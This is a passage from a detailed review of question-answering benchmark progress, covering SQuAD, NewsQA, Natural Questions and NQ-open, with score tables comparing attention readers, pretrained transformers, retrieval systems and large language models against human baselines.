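|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 67.4 | 88.7 | 21.3 | 65% |
| NewsQA, MRQA version | 43.5 | 59.1 | 15.6 | 28% |
| Natural Questions, MRQA version | 58.4 | 72.1 | 13.7 | 33% |
| DROP, MRQA version | 51.4 | 75.1 | 23.7 | 49% |

Replacing BiDAF with a pretrained transformer removed about two-thirds of the errors on SQuAD but less than a third on NewsQA. Unclear answer boundaries probably explain some of the difference, because pretraining on books and Wikipedia doesn't teach a model how many words of a CNN article a crowdworker would highlight as the answer.

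The complete SQuAD results show where the improvement came from. The table below also gives scores after training on only 1,000 SQuAD questions, and on two other benchmarks. In ReCoRD, systems fill a gap in a statement about a passage, while FuzzySyntheticQA consists of random words. All scores are exact match (EM). "Plain" marks versions without external linguistic features.

| Approach | SQuAD | SQuAD, 1,000 training questions | ReCoRD | FuzzySyntheticQA |
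|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention readers** | | | | |
| RaSoR | 64.9 | 15.5 | 33.0 | 37.0 |
| BiDAF | 67.4 | 8.0 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| DocumentReader | 69.7 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 49.3 |
| DocumentReader, plain | 69.2 | 30.7 | 29.5 | 49.2 |
| BiDAF++ | 69.5 | 18.6 | 34.9 | 56.9 |
| MnemonicReader | 73.0 | 30.7 | 39.0 | 61.5 |
| MnemonicReader, plain | 72.7 | 29.5 | 37.9 | 61.2 |
| QANet | 72.4 | 7.2 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
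| FusionNet | 72.9 | 37.5 | 30.9 | 64.7 |
| FusionNet, plain | 72.2 | 35.6 | 28.9 | 63.8 |
| **Pretrained transformers** | | | | |
| BERT-base | 81.5 | 31.8 | 58.5 | 4.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.2 | 49.1 | 67.2 | 40.1 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 87.3 | 69.2 | 72.9 | 0.7 |
| ALBERT-base | 81.9 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 44.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.1 | 76.4 | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 83.4 | 55.0 | 68.9 | 44.9 |
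| RoBERTa-large | 87.0 | 62.6 | 77.6 | 0.5 |
| ELECTRA-base | 85.9 | 62.1 | 69.6 | 44.9 |
| SpanBERT-base | 86.2 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 0.7 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.7 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 0.4 |

Two years of work on attention mechanisms raised SQuAD scores from BiDAF's 67.4 to 73.0. BERT-base then added 8.4 points, and better pretrained models, up to SpanBERT-large, added another 7.3. The transformer design can't explain all of this gain, because QANet also uses self-attention, without pretraining, and it did no better than the best recurrent readers. However, QANet is a much smaller network than BERT.

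The two versions of BERT-large make a cleaner comparison because they have the same network and pretraining text. Whole-word masking alone raised the score from 84.2 to 87.3, and from 49.1 to 69.2 with 1,000 training questions.

The second column perhaps shows most clearly what had changed. SpanBERT-large scored 75.0 after training on 1,000 SQuAD questions, higher than any attention reader trained on the full set of about 87,600. By 2019, systems had already learned English in pretraining and needed a benchmark's training set mostly to learn what form the answers should take.

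### Why BERT-base gained nothing on DROP

On the MRQA version of DROP, BERT-base did no better than the best attention readers, even though it led them by more than eight points on SQuAD. BERT-large scored 61.5 on the same dataset, and SpanBERT-large scored 75.1. These two models have the same size, architecture and pretraining text, so the 13.6-point gap comes mainly from differences in training. On SQuAD, their gap is only 4.6 points.

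Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is DROP's filtering against BiDAF. That BiDAF model was trained on SQuAD, so the filter removed many questions that SQuAD-style skills can solve. If BERT-base's lead came largely from answering such questions more reliably, the filter would have removed the lead too. But ReCoRD's questions were also filtered against an attention reader, and BERT-base still beat the best attention reader there by 19 points, so filtering alone does not seem enough to erase the lead.

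DROP's subject matter may partly explain SpanBERT's large gain, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. Even in the MRQA version, a system may have to compare numbers to find, say, who kicked the longest field goal. BERT splits many numbers into pieces, and filling in isolated pieces probably teaches a model little about which number is larger. SpanBERT masks spans, so it hides complete numbers more often.

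A shortage of training data may also explain BERT-base's poor result on DROP. When trained on 1,000 SQuAD questions, BERT-base scored 31.8, below FusionNet's 37.5, but with 10,000 it led by more than ten points. Fisch and colleagues released no training set for DROP, and Liu and colleagues do not explain which questions they trained on. If they had only a few thousand, the poor result would be much less surprising.

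### Did the benchmarks measure separate things?

Liu and colleagues introduced the term concurrence for the degree to which two benchmarks rank the same approaches in the same order. They measure it mainly with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of approaches. If C pairs come in the same order on both benchmarks and D pairs in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

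τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Twenty approaches make 190 pairs, so each value of τ corresponds to a number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. Liu and colleagues treat values above 0.80 as high, as a rough guide.

| Benchmarks compared | τ | Pairs in opposite orders, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and NewsQA | 0.87 | about 12 |
| SQuAD and Natural Questions | 0.84 | about 15 |
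| SQuAD and DROP | 0.77 | about 22 |
| Natural Questions and DROP | 0.69 | about 29 |

These approaches' ranking on SQuAD largely predicts their ranking on NewsQA, even though SQuAD uses Wikipedia paragraphs and NewsQA uses news articles. In the final version of the study, published in 2023, Liu and colleagues conclude that modeling improvements held broadly across benchmarks, although researchers had focused on only a few of them for years. The result is evidence that researchers had not merely learned SQuAD's peculiarities.

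A high τ is weaker evidence that the benchmarks measured the same abilities. Suppose two benchmarks both rank all ten pretrained models above all ten attention readers, but order the models within each group at random. They would agree on the 100 pairs that contain one model of each kind and on about half of the other 90, for an average τ of 0.53. Part of every high value in the table may therefore reflect only that pretraining helps. The 0.87 for SQuAD and NewsQA is well above 0.53, but the 0.69 for Natural Questions and DROP is much closer.

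DROP's lower agreement with SQuAD does not necessarily mean that it tests a different skill. Its MRQA development set has only 1,503 questions, so a score near 75 has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.3 for a score near 88 on SQuAD. If Liu and colleagues tested on that set, chance alone would reverse the order of some approaches with close scores. They also found that DROP agreed better with SQuAD within each group of ten than across all 20 approaches, so the two benchmarks differ largely in how much pretraining improves a model's results.

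Attention readers that did better on SQuAD also tended to be better at approximate word matching, as results on FuzzySyntheticQA show. Each passage in that dataset is 150 words drawn at random. To make a question, a program picks a word in the passage, copies the words around it and leaves a blank in its place. It then replaces some of the copied words with related ones, shuffles them slightly and drops about a fifth. The passages and questions are meaningless, yet the attention readers ranked similarly on FuzzySyntheticQA and SQuAD, with a τ of 0.78.

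The pretrained models did worse than the best attention readers on this test, and several scored close to zero. Scores that low may reflect failed training runs as much as real inability, since ALBERT-base reached 44.3. Replacing the random passages with real Wikipedia text didn't restore the pretrained models' lead. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second artificial benchmark from Wikidata, a database of facts. One of its questions might ask who worked for a "space agency" when the passage mentions only NASA. The passages and questions still don't read like English, but the ranking of all 20 approaches agreed closely with SQuAD's. A model can learn that NASA is a space agency from billions of words of text, and this kind of knowledge is plausibly part of what pretraining contributed on the human-written benchmarks.

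The study used the MRQA versions of the datasets, which limits how far these correlations apply to the original tests. An approach that was good at searching a page, declining to answer or doing arithmetic would not have scored higher on these versions as a result.

The choice of approaches also makes the benchmarks more likely to agree. Nearly all the attention readers come from papers that aimed at a high SQuAD score, and researchers seldom publish ideas that fail on the benchmark they are working on, so the sample has few methods that might have helped on NewsQA but hurt on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this bias and found some evidence of it. DocumentReader, which prepares its text in ways designed for SQuAD, scored about the same as BiDAF++ on SQuAD, but 72.7 against 79.2 on a fill-in-the-blank benchmark made from CNN articles. All 20 approaches also answer by marking a span,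 so the correlations can't show whether the benchmarks would rank language models that write their own answers in the same order.

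## How fast did NewsQA scores rise?

On NewsQA's original test set, the best published F1 rose from 50.0 in November 2016 to 66.3 in November 2018, and all of that gain came from attention-based readers. A pretrained model did not pass the human score of 69.4 until 2020, and then by less than a point. On the MRQA version, fine-tuned transformers were scoring above 69.4 by July 2019.

### Scores on the original data

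Trischler and colleagues released NewsQA with test scores for two systems, 50.0 F1 for match-LSTM and 48.2 for their own BARB. Match-LSTM had scored 70.3 on SQuAD. NewsQA's longer articles probably explain part of the drop, but not all of it. Trischler and colleagues also checked how often the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question, counting rare words more heavily. It was there 79.4 percent of the time on SQuAD and 35.4 percent of the time on NewsQA. SQuAD stayed easier on this test even when they joined its paragraphs into texts as long as news articles.

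The first large gain came from a simpler network. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) describes FastQA, which runs one recurrent network over the article and marks each word that matches or resembles a word in the question. FastQA has no layer for comparing article and question word by word, yet it scored 55.7 F1. FastQAExt, which adds such a layer, scored 56.1 on the test set and slightly less than FastQA on the development set. FastQA beat match-LSTM by almost six points within four months, which suggests that the 2016 scores were a low starting point.

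*A Question-Focused Multi-Factor Attention Network for Question Answering* (Kundu and Ng, 2018) introduced AMANDA, a network that scored 63.7. It relates each word in the article to every other word, so it can connect facts from different sentences. It also uses the question word and the word after it, such as "how many", as a clue to the type of answer. DECAPROP, introduced in *Densely Connected Attention Propagation for Reading Comprehension* (Tay, Luu and colleagues, 2018), scored 66.3. It compares the article and question at every layer of the network instead of at one stage, but still uses fixed GloVe word vectors.

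BERT's 512-token limit was a handicap on NewsQA's long articles. In 2020, Ding, Zhou and colleagues reported in *CogLTX* that RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, scored 66.3 F1 when it read the articles through a sliding window, the same score as DECAPROP. Their own system, CogLTX, used the smaller RoBERTa-base and scored 70.1, the first known score above 69.4 on the original data. In CogLTX, one model rates blocks of up to 63 tokens for relevance to the question, and a second model marks the answer in the best blocks, which together fit into 512 tokens. Ding and colleagues describe the full set of 119,633 questions and compare their result with original test scores, so the result very probably belongs in this series.

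An earlier experiment shows how much depends on finding the right sentence. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) trained an attention reader called S-Reader on full NewsQA articles, and it scored 63.8 F1. Given only the sentence containing the answer, it scored 75.5, six points above the human score. With sentences chosen by their automatic selector, MINIMAL, it scored 63.2 but trained fifteen times faster. S-Reader could already process the whole article, so selecting sentences mostly saved time. RoBERTa could not, which may be why selecting text helped it much more.

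| Date | System | EM | F1 | Share of the 2016 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | BARB | 34.1 | 48.2 | |
| November 2016 | match-LSTM | 34.9 | 50.0 | 0% |
| March 2017 | FastQA | 41.9 | 55.7 | 29% |
| March 2017 | FastQAExt | 42.8 | 56.1 | 31% |
| January 2018 | AMANDA | 48.4 | 63.7 | 71% |
| May 2018 | S-Reader with MINIMAL (development set) | 50.1 | 63.2 | 69% |
| November 2018 | DECAPROP | 53.1 | 66.3 | 84% |
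| 2020 | RoBERTa-large, sliding window | 49.6 | 66.3 | 84% |
| 2020 | CogLTX | 55.2 | 70.1 | 104% |
| 2016 | People (1,000 development questions) | 46.5 | 69.4 | 100% |

Trischler and colleagues give the original gap as 19.8 points, using the development-set score of 49.6 that both their systems achieved. The last column uses match-LSTM's test score instead, which makes the gap 19.4. MINIMAL is the exception to this use of test scores. Its scores are almost certainly development scores, because Min and colleagues compare them with FastQA's development scores, although Ding and colleagues list them beside test scores.

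CogLTX scored 0.7 points higher than people, but the human score alone has a standard error of up to 1.5, so the two are best treated as tied. The choice of questions does not seem to have distorted the comparison much, because BARB scored 50.1 on the 1,000 questions that people answered and 49.6 on the whole development set.

### Scores on the MRQA version

In July 2019, Joshi and colleagues published F1 scores for several versions of BERT-large on the MRQA edition of NewsQA. Google's original model scored 68.8, their more careful reproduction 71.0, and SpanBERT 73.6. With about 2,100 test questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the difference between the original BERT and the human score of 69.4 could be chance. SpanBERT's 4.2-point lead over the human score is probably real. The MRQA format dates from 2019, so any earlier score above 69.4 could have come at most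 a few months before these.

Calling this human parity is generous, because the human score of 69.4 comes from people who answered questions about full articles. People might also have scored higher on the shortened MRQA articles, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A single curve through both editions would also show NewsQA scores falling, from 73.6 in 2019 to 70.1 in 2020. Correcting for the difference would require scores on the two editions to be consistently related, and there is no sign of that among the few models with scores on both. The MRQA figures below come from Liu and colleagues.

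| Model | EM, original data | EM, MRQA version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 37.1 | 43.5 | +6.4 |
| S-Reader (original) and DocumentReader (MRQA) | 50.7 | 46.3 | −4.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 49.6 | 59.1 | +9.5 |

The middle row compares two similar models, since S-Reader is a simplified version of DocumentReader, and the row's 50.7 is a development score. Even so, this type of model did worse on what should be the easier edition, while RoBERTa-large scored almost ten points higher on it. RoBERTa may have benefited more from shorter articles because of its 512-token limit. Different teams also ran these models with different settings, which can affect scores as much as the edition does.

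Two measurements of BERT-base on the MRQA version of NewsQA differ by 3.4 EM points. Liu and colleagues reported 52.6, while *Momentum Contrastive Pre-training for Question Answering* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported 49.2. This difference is larger than the F1 gap between DECAPROP and people.

### Exact match passed the human score first

In January 2018, nine months before BERT appeared, AMANDA scored 48.4 EM on NewsQA, above the human score of 46.5, but its F1 was still 5.7 points below the human score. AMANDA's 1.9-point EM lead could be due to chance, but DECAPROP's 6.6-point lead is too large for that. DECAPROP's F1 was also below the human score.

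On the MRQA version, five of the ten attention readers that Liu and colleagues tested also beat the human score of 46.5 EM. Their scores ranged from 47.0 for QANet to 49.0 for FusionNet, and BiDAF++ tied the human score. That score comes from the original data, though, so AMANDA and DECAPROP are the better evidence.

Long answers make such results possible. Weissenborn and colleagues limited one of their models to answers of at most ten words, and calculated that this capped its accuracy at about 95 percent on SQuAD and 87 percent on NewsQA. Roughly one NewsQA answer in eight is therefore longer than ten words. A model that leaves out one word of a twelve-word answer still gets an F1 of 0.96, but an EM of 0.

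People's EM was 22.9 points below their F1, compared with gaps of 15.3 points for AMANDA and 13.2 for DECAPROP. The four human readers probably found the right part of the article more often than either system, but the systems had learned from the training set where crowdworkers tend to start and end their answers. An EM above the human score of 46.5 is therefore weak evidence that a system reads NewsQA articles better than people do. F1 is the fairer measure for deciding when systems matched people, though the crowdworkers' habits affect it as well.

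Finding the right sentence doesn't solve the boundary problem either. Given only the answer sentence, S-Reader had an EM of 59.2, so it failed to reproduce the reference answer for about four questions in ten. Some of those answers were surely wrong, but an F1 of 75.5 suggests that many overlapped with the reference.

### How quickly did the gap close?

Attention readers closed 16.3 points of the original 19.4-point gap in two years, or about 8 points (42 percent of the gap) a year. They gained 13.7 of those points in the first fourteen months and 2.6 in the next ten. Pretrained transformers then added 3.8 points in roughly two years, or just under 2 points (about 10 percent of the original gap) a year.

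Controlled runs on the MRQA version, in which one team trained and tuned every model, suggest that progress sped up once pretraining arrived, although the rates above suggest that it slowed down. The ten attention readers scored between 43.5 EM (BiDAF) and 49.0 (FusionNet), a range of 5.5 points. BERT-base scored 52.6, BERT-large 55.0 and ALBERT-xxlarge, the best pretrained model, 61.2, about 12 points above FusionNet.

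The published history on the original data probably overstates the first rate and understates the second. Some of the rise from 50.0 reflects a weak starting point, as FastQA's result suggests. Few scores are available after 2018. The only transformers in Ding and colleagues' comparison are RoBERTa-large and CogLTX, and they used RoBERTa-base for CogLTX to keep it similar in size to earlier systems. A larger model with the same way of selecting text might well have passed 70.1. The two-year gap between DECAPROP and parity reflects the choice of experiments and the 512-token limit at least as much as what pretrained models could do.

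A comparable yearly rate in F1 can't be calculated for the MRQA version, because Joshi and colleagues tested only BERT and its variants, and Liu and colleagues report EM for all their approaches from a single study. The best available measure of F1 progress on that version is the 4.8-point gain from the original BERT to SpanBERT, which were published nine months apart.

### What researchers used NewsQA for later

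By 2019, researchers were already starting to use NewsQA as one of several datasets in a larger evaluation. Joshi and colleagues used it with four other MRQA datasets to check that SpanBERT's gains on SQuAD carried over, and Liu and colleagues included it among 32 benchmarks. In 2020, Ding and colleagues still tried to beat the leading system, DECAPROP, on NewsQA, but they had chosen the dataset to test long texts. Researchers seem to have stopped using it to compare leading systems around then, though this date is based on a handful of papers and a later comparison may exist.

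NewsQA was still useful in 2022 to Hu and colleagues, who wanted to improve a common form of extra pretraining. In it, a program removes a phrase from a sentence and the model must find that phrase in a related passage. These fill-in-the-blank queries don't look like questions people ask. Their method, MCROSS, pairs each query with a natural question, written by another model, that has the same answer. It trains the first model to point to the same place in the passage for both.

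The main comparisons with MCROSS all used BERT-base. With NewsQA's own training questions, plain BERT-base reached 64.3 F1 on the MRQA version of NewsQA, and MCROSS reached 67.9. The MCROSS score was 5.7 points below SpanBERT's from three years earlier, but this did not matter because the aim was to compare training methods on a small model.

The second use of NewsQA was to test transfer, and Hu and colleagues also ran the models on it without any NewsQA training. BERT-base scored 3.6 F1 because it had not been trained to mark answers. A model with fill-in-the-blank pretraining scored 9.6, and MCROSS scored 34.8. Most of that improvement came from the natural-looking questions. A model pretrained on those alone scored 34.0, and a version of MCROSS that trained on both kinds of query, but was not trained to bring its predictions for the two closer together, scored 35.7. The program that generated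 the natural-looking questions was trained on SQuAD, so the experiment measures how much SQuAD-style questions help with news articles.

These transfer scores leave far more room for improvement than the scores after full training, which helps explain why an old benchmark could remain useful for testing transfer. Large language models would be the natural systems to test next, since they can answer without training on NewsQA. However, no primary source from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a NewsQA score for one, so the published results for leading systems effectively end with fine-tuned models of the BERT family.

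## How fast did Natural Questions scores rise?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues released Natural Questions in January 2019. Ten months later, a single model scored above an individual human annotator on both long and short answers. By May 2020 the best system had closed about 70 percent of the gap between the first baseline and the super-annotator, the pooled answers of twenty people. Progress then slowed, and no published system is known to have reached the super-annotator's scores. Researchers had also turned the questions into a second test, NQ-open, which gives systems no page to read, and its scores are recorded separately.

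### The first year

The baselines published with the dataset were attention-based reading models. The best one for long answers used one network to choose a paragraph and another to mark a short answer inside it. On the hidden test set, it scored 55.0 F1 on long answers and 31.5 on short ones. Another baseline, DocumentQA, scored higher on short answers (35.1) but lower on long ones (45.7).

Alberti and colleagues' BERT system, BERT-joint, appeared the same month. It used one network for both tasks, finding a short answer first and then returning the paragraph or table around it as the long answer. It scored 66.2 on long answers and 52.1 on short ones. Pretraining had added 11 points on long answers and at least 17 on short ones within weeks of the benchmark's release, so Natural Questions, unlike NewsQA, has almost no history of gradual progress by attention readers.

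The next gains were small. In *Span Selection Pre-training for Question Answering*, Glass, Gliozzo and colleagues (2019) trained BERT further on finding answers in text. A program removed a phrase from a Wikipedia sentence and searched for another passage containing it, and the model had to mark the phrase in that passage. In one example, the sentence described an Imagist poem with the author's name removed, and the passage named Ezra Pound. After 100 million of these examples, BERT-large's development-set scores rose from 64.7 to 65.9 on long answers and from 52.7 to 54.2 on short ones. The paper's abstract gives the short-answer gain over BERT-large as 3 points, but the results show a gain that large only for BERT-base.

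In *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering*, Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues (2019) scored higher with simpler steps. They fine-tuned the whole-word-masking version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, and then on Natural Questions. With an extra attention layer, the model reached 68.2 and 57.2 on the development set. Adding 100,000 questions from other reading datasets did not help.

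They also combined four models into an ensemble, which averages the models' scores for each possible answer. On part of the development set, the ensemble scored 70.8 on long answers and 59.7 on short answers. Its short-answer score was already above the single annotator's 57.5 in September 2019. Pan and colleagues warn that a small change in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, could move F1 by a couple of points. A one-point difference between two papers from this period is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

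*RikiNet* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2020) was the first large improvement on BERT-joint. A single model submitted on November 7, 2019 scored 74.3 on long answers and 57.9 on short ones. RikiNet adds several layers on top of BERT. In some of these, each token exchanges information only with tokens in its own paragraph, and only the 256 tokens that seem most important in each window take part. The system averages the token vectors in each paragraph to score the paragraph as a long answer. It then uses that result to predict where the short answer starts and ends, and finally what type of answer the question needs.

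The full system scored 73.9 on long answers and 57.7 on short answers on the development set. Without the added layers, the same pretrained model scored 65.9 and 55.1. The benchmark-specific design therefore added eight points on long answers but only 2.6 on short answers, with no change in pretraining.

### Did RikiNet really match a person?

RikiNet's single model scored 74.3 F1 on long answers and 57.9 on short answers, compared with 73.4 and 57.5 for a single human annotator. Both leads are well within the sampling error of the human scores, so the model effectively tied with the annotator, which counts as human parity.

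The annotator and RikiNet also had similar long-answer scores but differed in precision and recall. The annotator had a precision of 80.4 and a recall of 67.6, while RikiNet had 74.2 and 74.4. RikiNet found more of the answers, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. The scoring rule tends to reward answering more often.

Systems have another small advantage. They attach a confidence score to each answer, and the official scoring program finds the cut-off that gives the highest F1. Nobody adjusted the annotator's willingness to answer in this way.

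On November 29, an ensemble of three RikiNet models built on RoBERTa raised the scores to 76.1 and 61.3. That December, Glass and colleagues put the remaining gap to human performance at 15 percent. They were evidently comparing systems with the super-annotator, since the best systems had already passed the single annotator.

### Reflection Net's second model

In *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer*, Wang, Shou and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce wrong answers, especially to questions the page does not answer. Their system, Reflection Net, adds a second model to check the first one's answer.

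The first model's own scores are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. They are not probabilities, and a score of 8 on one question may not mean the same as a score of 8 on another. The model also trains on only a few of the windows without an answer, but it has to process all of them when it answers a new question. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the system in stages:

1. Train a reading model to find answers in the usual way.
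2. Run it over all the training pages and keep its highest-scoring answer to each question. Label the answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not.
3. Make a copy of the reading model and train the copy to predict these labels. It receives the text with the proposed answer marked, along with 42 numbers from the reading model, such as its highest start and end probabilities.
4. On a new question, return the proposed answer only if the second model's estimate that it is correct exceeds a cut-off.

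The training loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability and y is the label. For a wrong answer, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of only 0.1, so training heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. The second model cannot suggest a different answer.

The following counts are for long answers on the development set, with a single RoBERTa reading model.

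| Outcome | Reading model alone | With the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 3,324 | 3,347 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 446 | 334 |
| Answerable, no answer given | 838 | 927 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 725 | 534 |
| Unanswerable, no answer given | 2,497 | 2,688 |

Without the second model, 3,324 of the system's 4,495 answers are correct, a precision of 0.739. With it, 3,347 of 4,215 are correct, a precision of 0.794. Recall rises only from 0.721 to 0.726, and F1 rises from 73.0 to 75.9. The number of correct answers increases slightly because better confidence estimates let the system keep some that it previously withheld.

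A much smaller network that used only the 42 numbers reached 74.1, so more than a third of the improvement came from information already in the reading model but missing from its usual confidence score. The reading model stayed the same, so the gain came from better decisions about when to answer.

An ensemble version of Reflection Net led both leaderboards on May 20, 2020, scoring 77.2 on long answers and 64.1 on short ones. It was 10 points behind the super-annotator on long answers, but the gap was much wider at 90 percent precision, where Reflection Net found 53.3 percent of the long answers and the super-annotator found 84.6 percent.

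### Reading more of the page at once

Most of these systems read a page through 512-token windows, while half of the pages are longer than about 4,000 tokens. Later systems changed self-attention so that a model could read several thousand tokens at once. *ETC* (Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues, 2020) limited most tokens to exchanging information with their neighbors and with a small set of global tokens, which could exchange information with the whole input. The global tokens included one for each paragraph or sentence. A fact near the top of the page could then influence a token near the bottom through a global token. For a fixed number of global tokens, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

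Ainslie and colleagues tested the effect of input length by raising it from 512 to 4,096 tokens with the other settings unchanged. The long-answer score on the development set rose from 64.5 to 69.2, and the short-answer score from 47.8 to 49.7. On the test set, their large model, which started from RoBERTa's weights, scored 77.8 for long answers, which ranked first on the leaderboard, and 57.9 for short answers, which ranked 18th. *Big Bird* (2020) reports the same scores for BigBird-ETC, which is the same model under another name, so the two papers should count as one result.

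*Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model that attends to nearby tokens individually and to summaries of groups of more distant tokens. In small-scale tests, the model did better when the summaries covered 512 tokens on each side than when they covered the entire input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very distant tokens contain too little useful information. An ensemble of three Poolingformer models scored 79.8 on long answers and 61.6 on short ones.

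Longer inputs helped more with long answers than with short ones, probably in part because choosing a paragraph requires comparing it with others on the page, while a short answer depends mostly on where the annotators began and ended their highlighting. The comparison is also complicated because ETC was a single model and most of its rivals were ensembles.

### How much of the gap did systems close?

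The table gives test scores for systems and the published scores for people. The last two columns measure progress from the pipeline baseline (0 percent) to the super-annotator (100 percent).

| Date | System | Long F1 | Short F1 | Long gap closed | Short gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | DocumentQA | 45.7 | 35.1 | | |
| January 2019 | Pipeline baseline | 55.0 | 31.5 | 0% | 0% |
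| January 2019 | BERT-joint | 66.2 | 52.1 | 35% | 47% |
| November 7, 2019 | RikiNet, single model | 74.3 | 57.9 | 60% | 60% |
| November 29, 2019 | RikiNet, ensemble | 76.1 | 61.3 | 66% | 67% |
| May 2020 | Reflection Net, ensemble | 77.2 | 64.1 | 69% | 74% |
| 2020 | ETC (BigBird-ETC), single model | 77.8 | 57.9 | 71% | 60% |
| May 2021 | Poolingformer, ensemble | 79.8 | 61.6 | 77% | 68% |
| 2019 | Single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 | 57% | 59% |
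| 2019 | Super-annotator | 87.2 | 75.7 | 100% | 100% |

For Reflection Net's long answers, the calculation is (77.2 − 55.0) / (87.2 − 55.0), or 69 percent. For short answers it is (64.1 − 31.5) / (75.7 − 31.5), or 74 percent. The short-answer figure falls to 71 percent if the starting point is DocumentQA, the better baseline for short answers. Wang and colleagues also list slightly lower scores for the pipeline baseline, 53.9 and 29.0, which would raise each share by about one point.

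Progress slowed sharply after 2019. The best long-answer score rose by 21.1 points within a year, from the pipeline baseline to the RikiNet ensemble, but by only 3.7 more over the following year and a half. No paper in this series improved on Reflection Net's short-answer score of 64.1.

These later systems also make the lead over a single annotator more convincing. Poolingformer was 6.4 points ahead on long answers, more than twice the human score's standard error of 2.5 to 3 points. Reflection Net's lead of 6.6 points on short answers is close to the limit of what chance could explain.

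*A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (Jiang, Dang and Tong, 2023) still listed 79.8 and 64.1 as the best test scores in May 2023, which are 7.4 and 11.6 points below the super-annotator. The review covered papers on efficient models, and many leaderboard entries never had a paper. No published result is known to have reached the super-annotator's scores, but an unpublished system may have scored higher than those listed.

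### NQ-open: finding the page as well

In the original task, Google supplies the right Wikipedia page, or at least a plausible one. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) removed this page. The open version keeps only questions with a short answer of up to five tokens (*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, 2021). Its usual test set has 3,610 questions from the original development set, because the official test answers are hidden.

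NQ-open is also scored differently. It uses exact match on the answer text, after SQuAD's normalization, so a system can get credit for the right words wherever it found them. Every question has an answer, so a system never has to decide whether to abstain. An NQ-open score of 60 is therefore not comparable to a short-answer F1 of 60 on the original task.

Lee and colleagues trained a system called ORQA to search Wikipedia and mark an answer in what it found. It scored 33.3. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, raised this to 41.5 with a better way of searching. Their system, DPR, uses one BERT model to turn a question into a vector and another to turn each Wikipedia passage into a vector. The relevance of passage p to question q is the dot product of the two:

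s(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises this number for a passage that contains the answer and lowers it for other passages. DPR can therefore match a question about a "bad guy" to a passage about a "villain", though they share no important words. DPR needs to compute the passage vectors only once, so searching millions of passages is practical. For 78 percent of the questions, at least one of DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer, compared with 59 percent for a standard keyword search.

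The next improvement came mainly from how the system read the retrieved passages. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes up to 100 passages separately, each together with the question, and then writes one answer while attending to all of them. This takes less computation than full self-attention across 100 passages but still lets the system combine evidence. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 51.4.

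Atlas, from Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), used the same reading method and trained the search and answering components together. It scored 42.4 after training on only 64 questions and 60.4 with the full training set. The full-set score rose to 64.0 when Atlas searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, close to when annotators marked the reference answers. Some apparent errors were therefore probably due to a mismatch between newer text and older answers.

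### Answering from memory

A language model can also attempt NQ-open questions without searching. This tests which facts the model retained from its training text and involves little reading comprehension. *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019) cites a score of 4.1 for the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year. GPT-3 reached 29.9 in 2020 with 64 worked examples in its input, and Google's PaLM reached 39.6 in 2022.

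Scores have changed much less since then. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 gives 40.0 for the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and 41.5 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each with five examples. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 gives 36.1 for its 27-billion-parameter model. LLM Stats' *NQ* page, which tracks published scores, lists 36.5 for IBM's Granite 3.3 8B Base, also from 2025.

| Year | System | Searches for text? | Examples from the benchmark | Exact match |
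|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | None | 4.1 |
| 2019 | ORQA | Yes | Full training set | 33.3 |
| 2020 | DPR | Yes | Full training set | 41.5 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 64 in the input | 29.9 |
| 2020 | Fusion-in-Decoder | Yes | Full training set | 51.4 |
| 2022 | PaLM | No | A few in the input | 39.6 |
| 2022 | Atlas | Yes | Full training set | 64.0 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 in the input | 41.5 |
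| 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | No | 5 in the input | 36.1 |

Developers of leading models now seem to give the benchmark little attention. LLM Reference's *NaturalQ*, another tracker, ranked only six models in November 2026, with scores from 25.1 to 47.5. The top model, DeepSeek Coder V2 Instruct, dates from 2024. Trackers miss some results, but no 2026 primary source with a score for a leading model seems to be available. The flat scores of 2024 and 2025 therefore don't show how well current models would do.

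### Correct answers that exact match rejects

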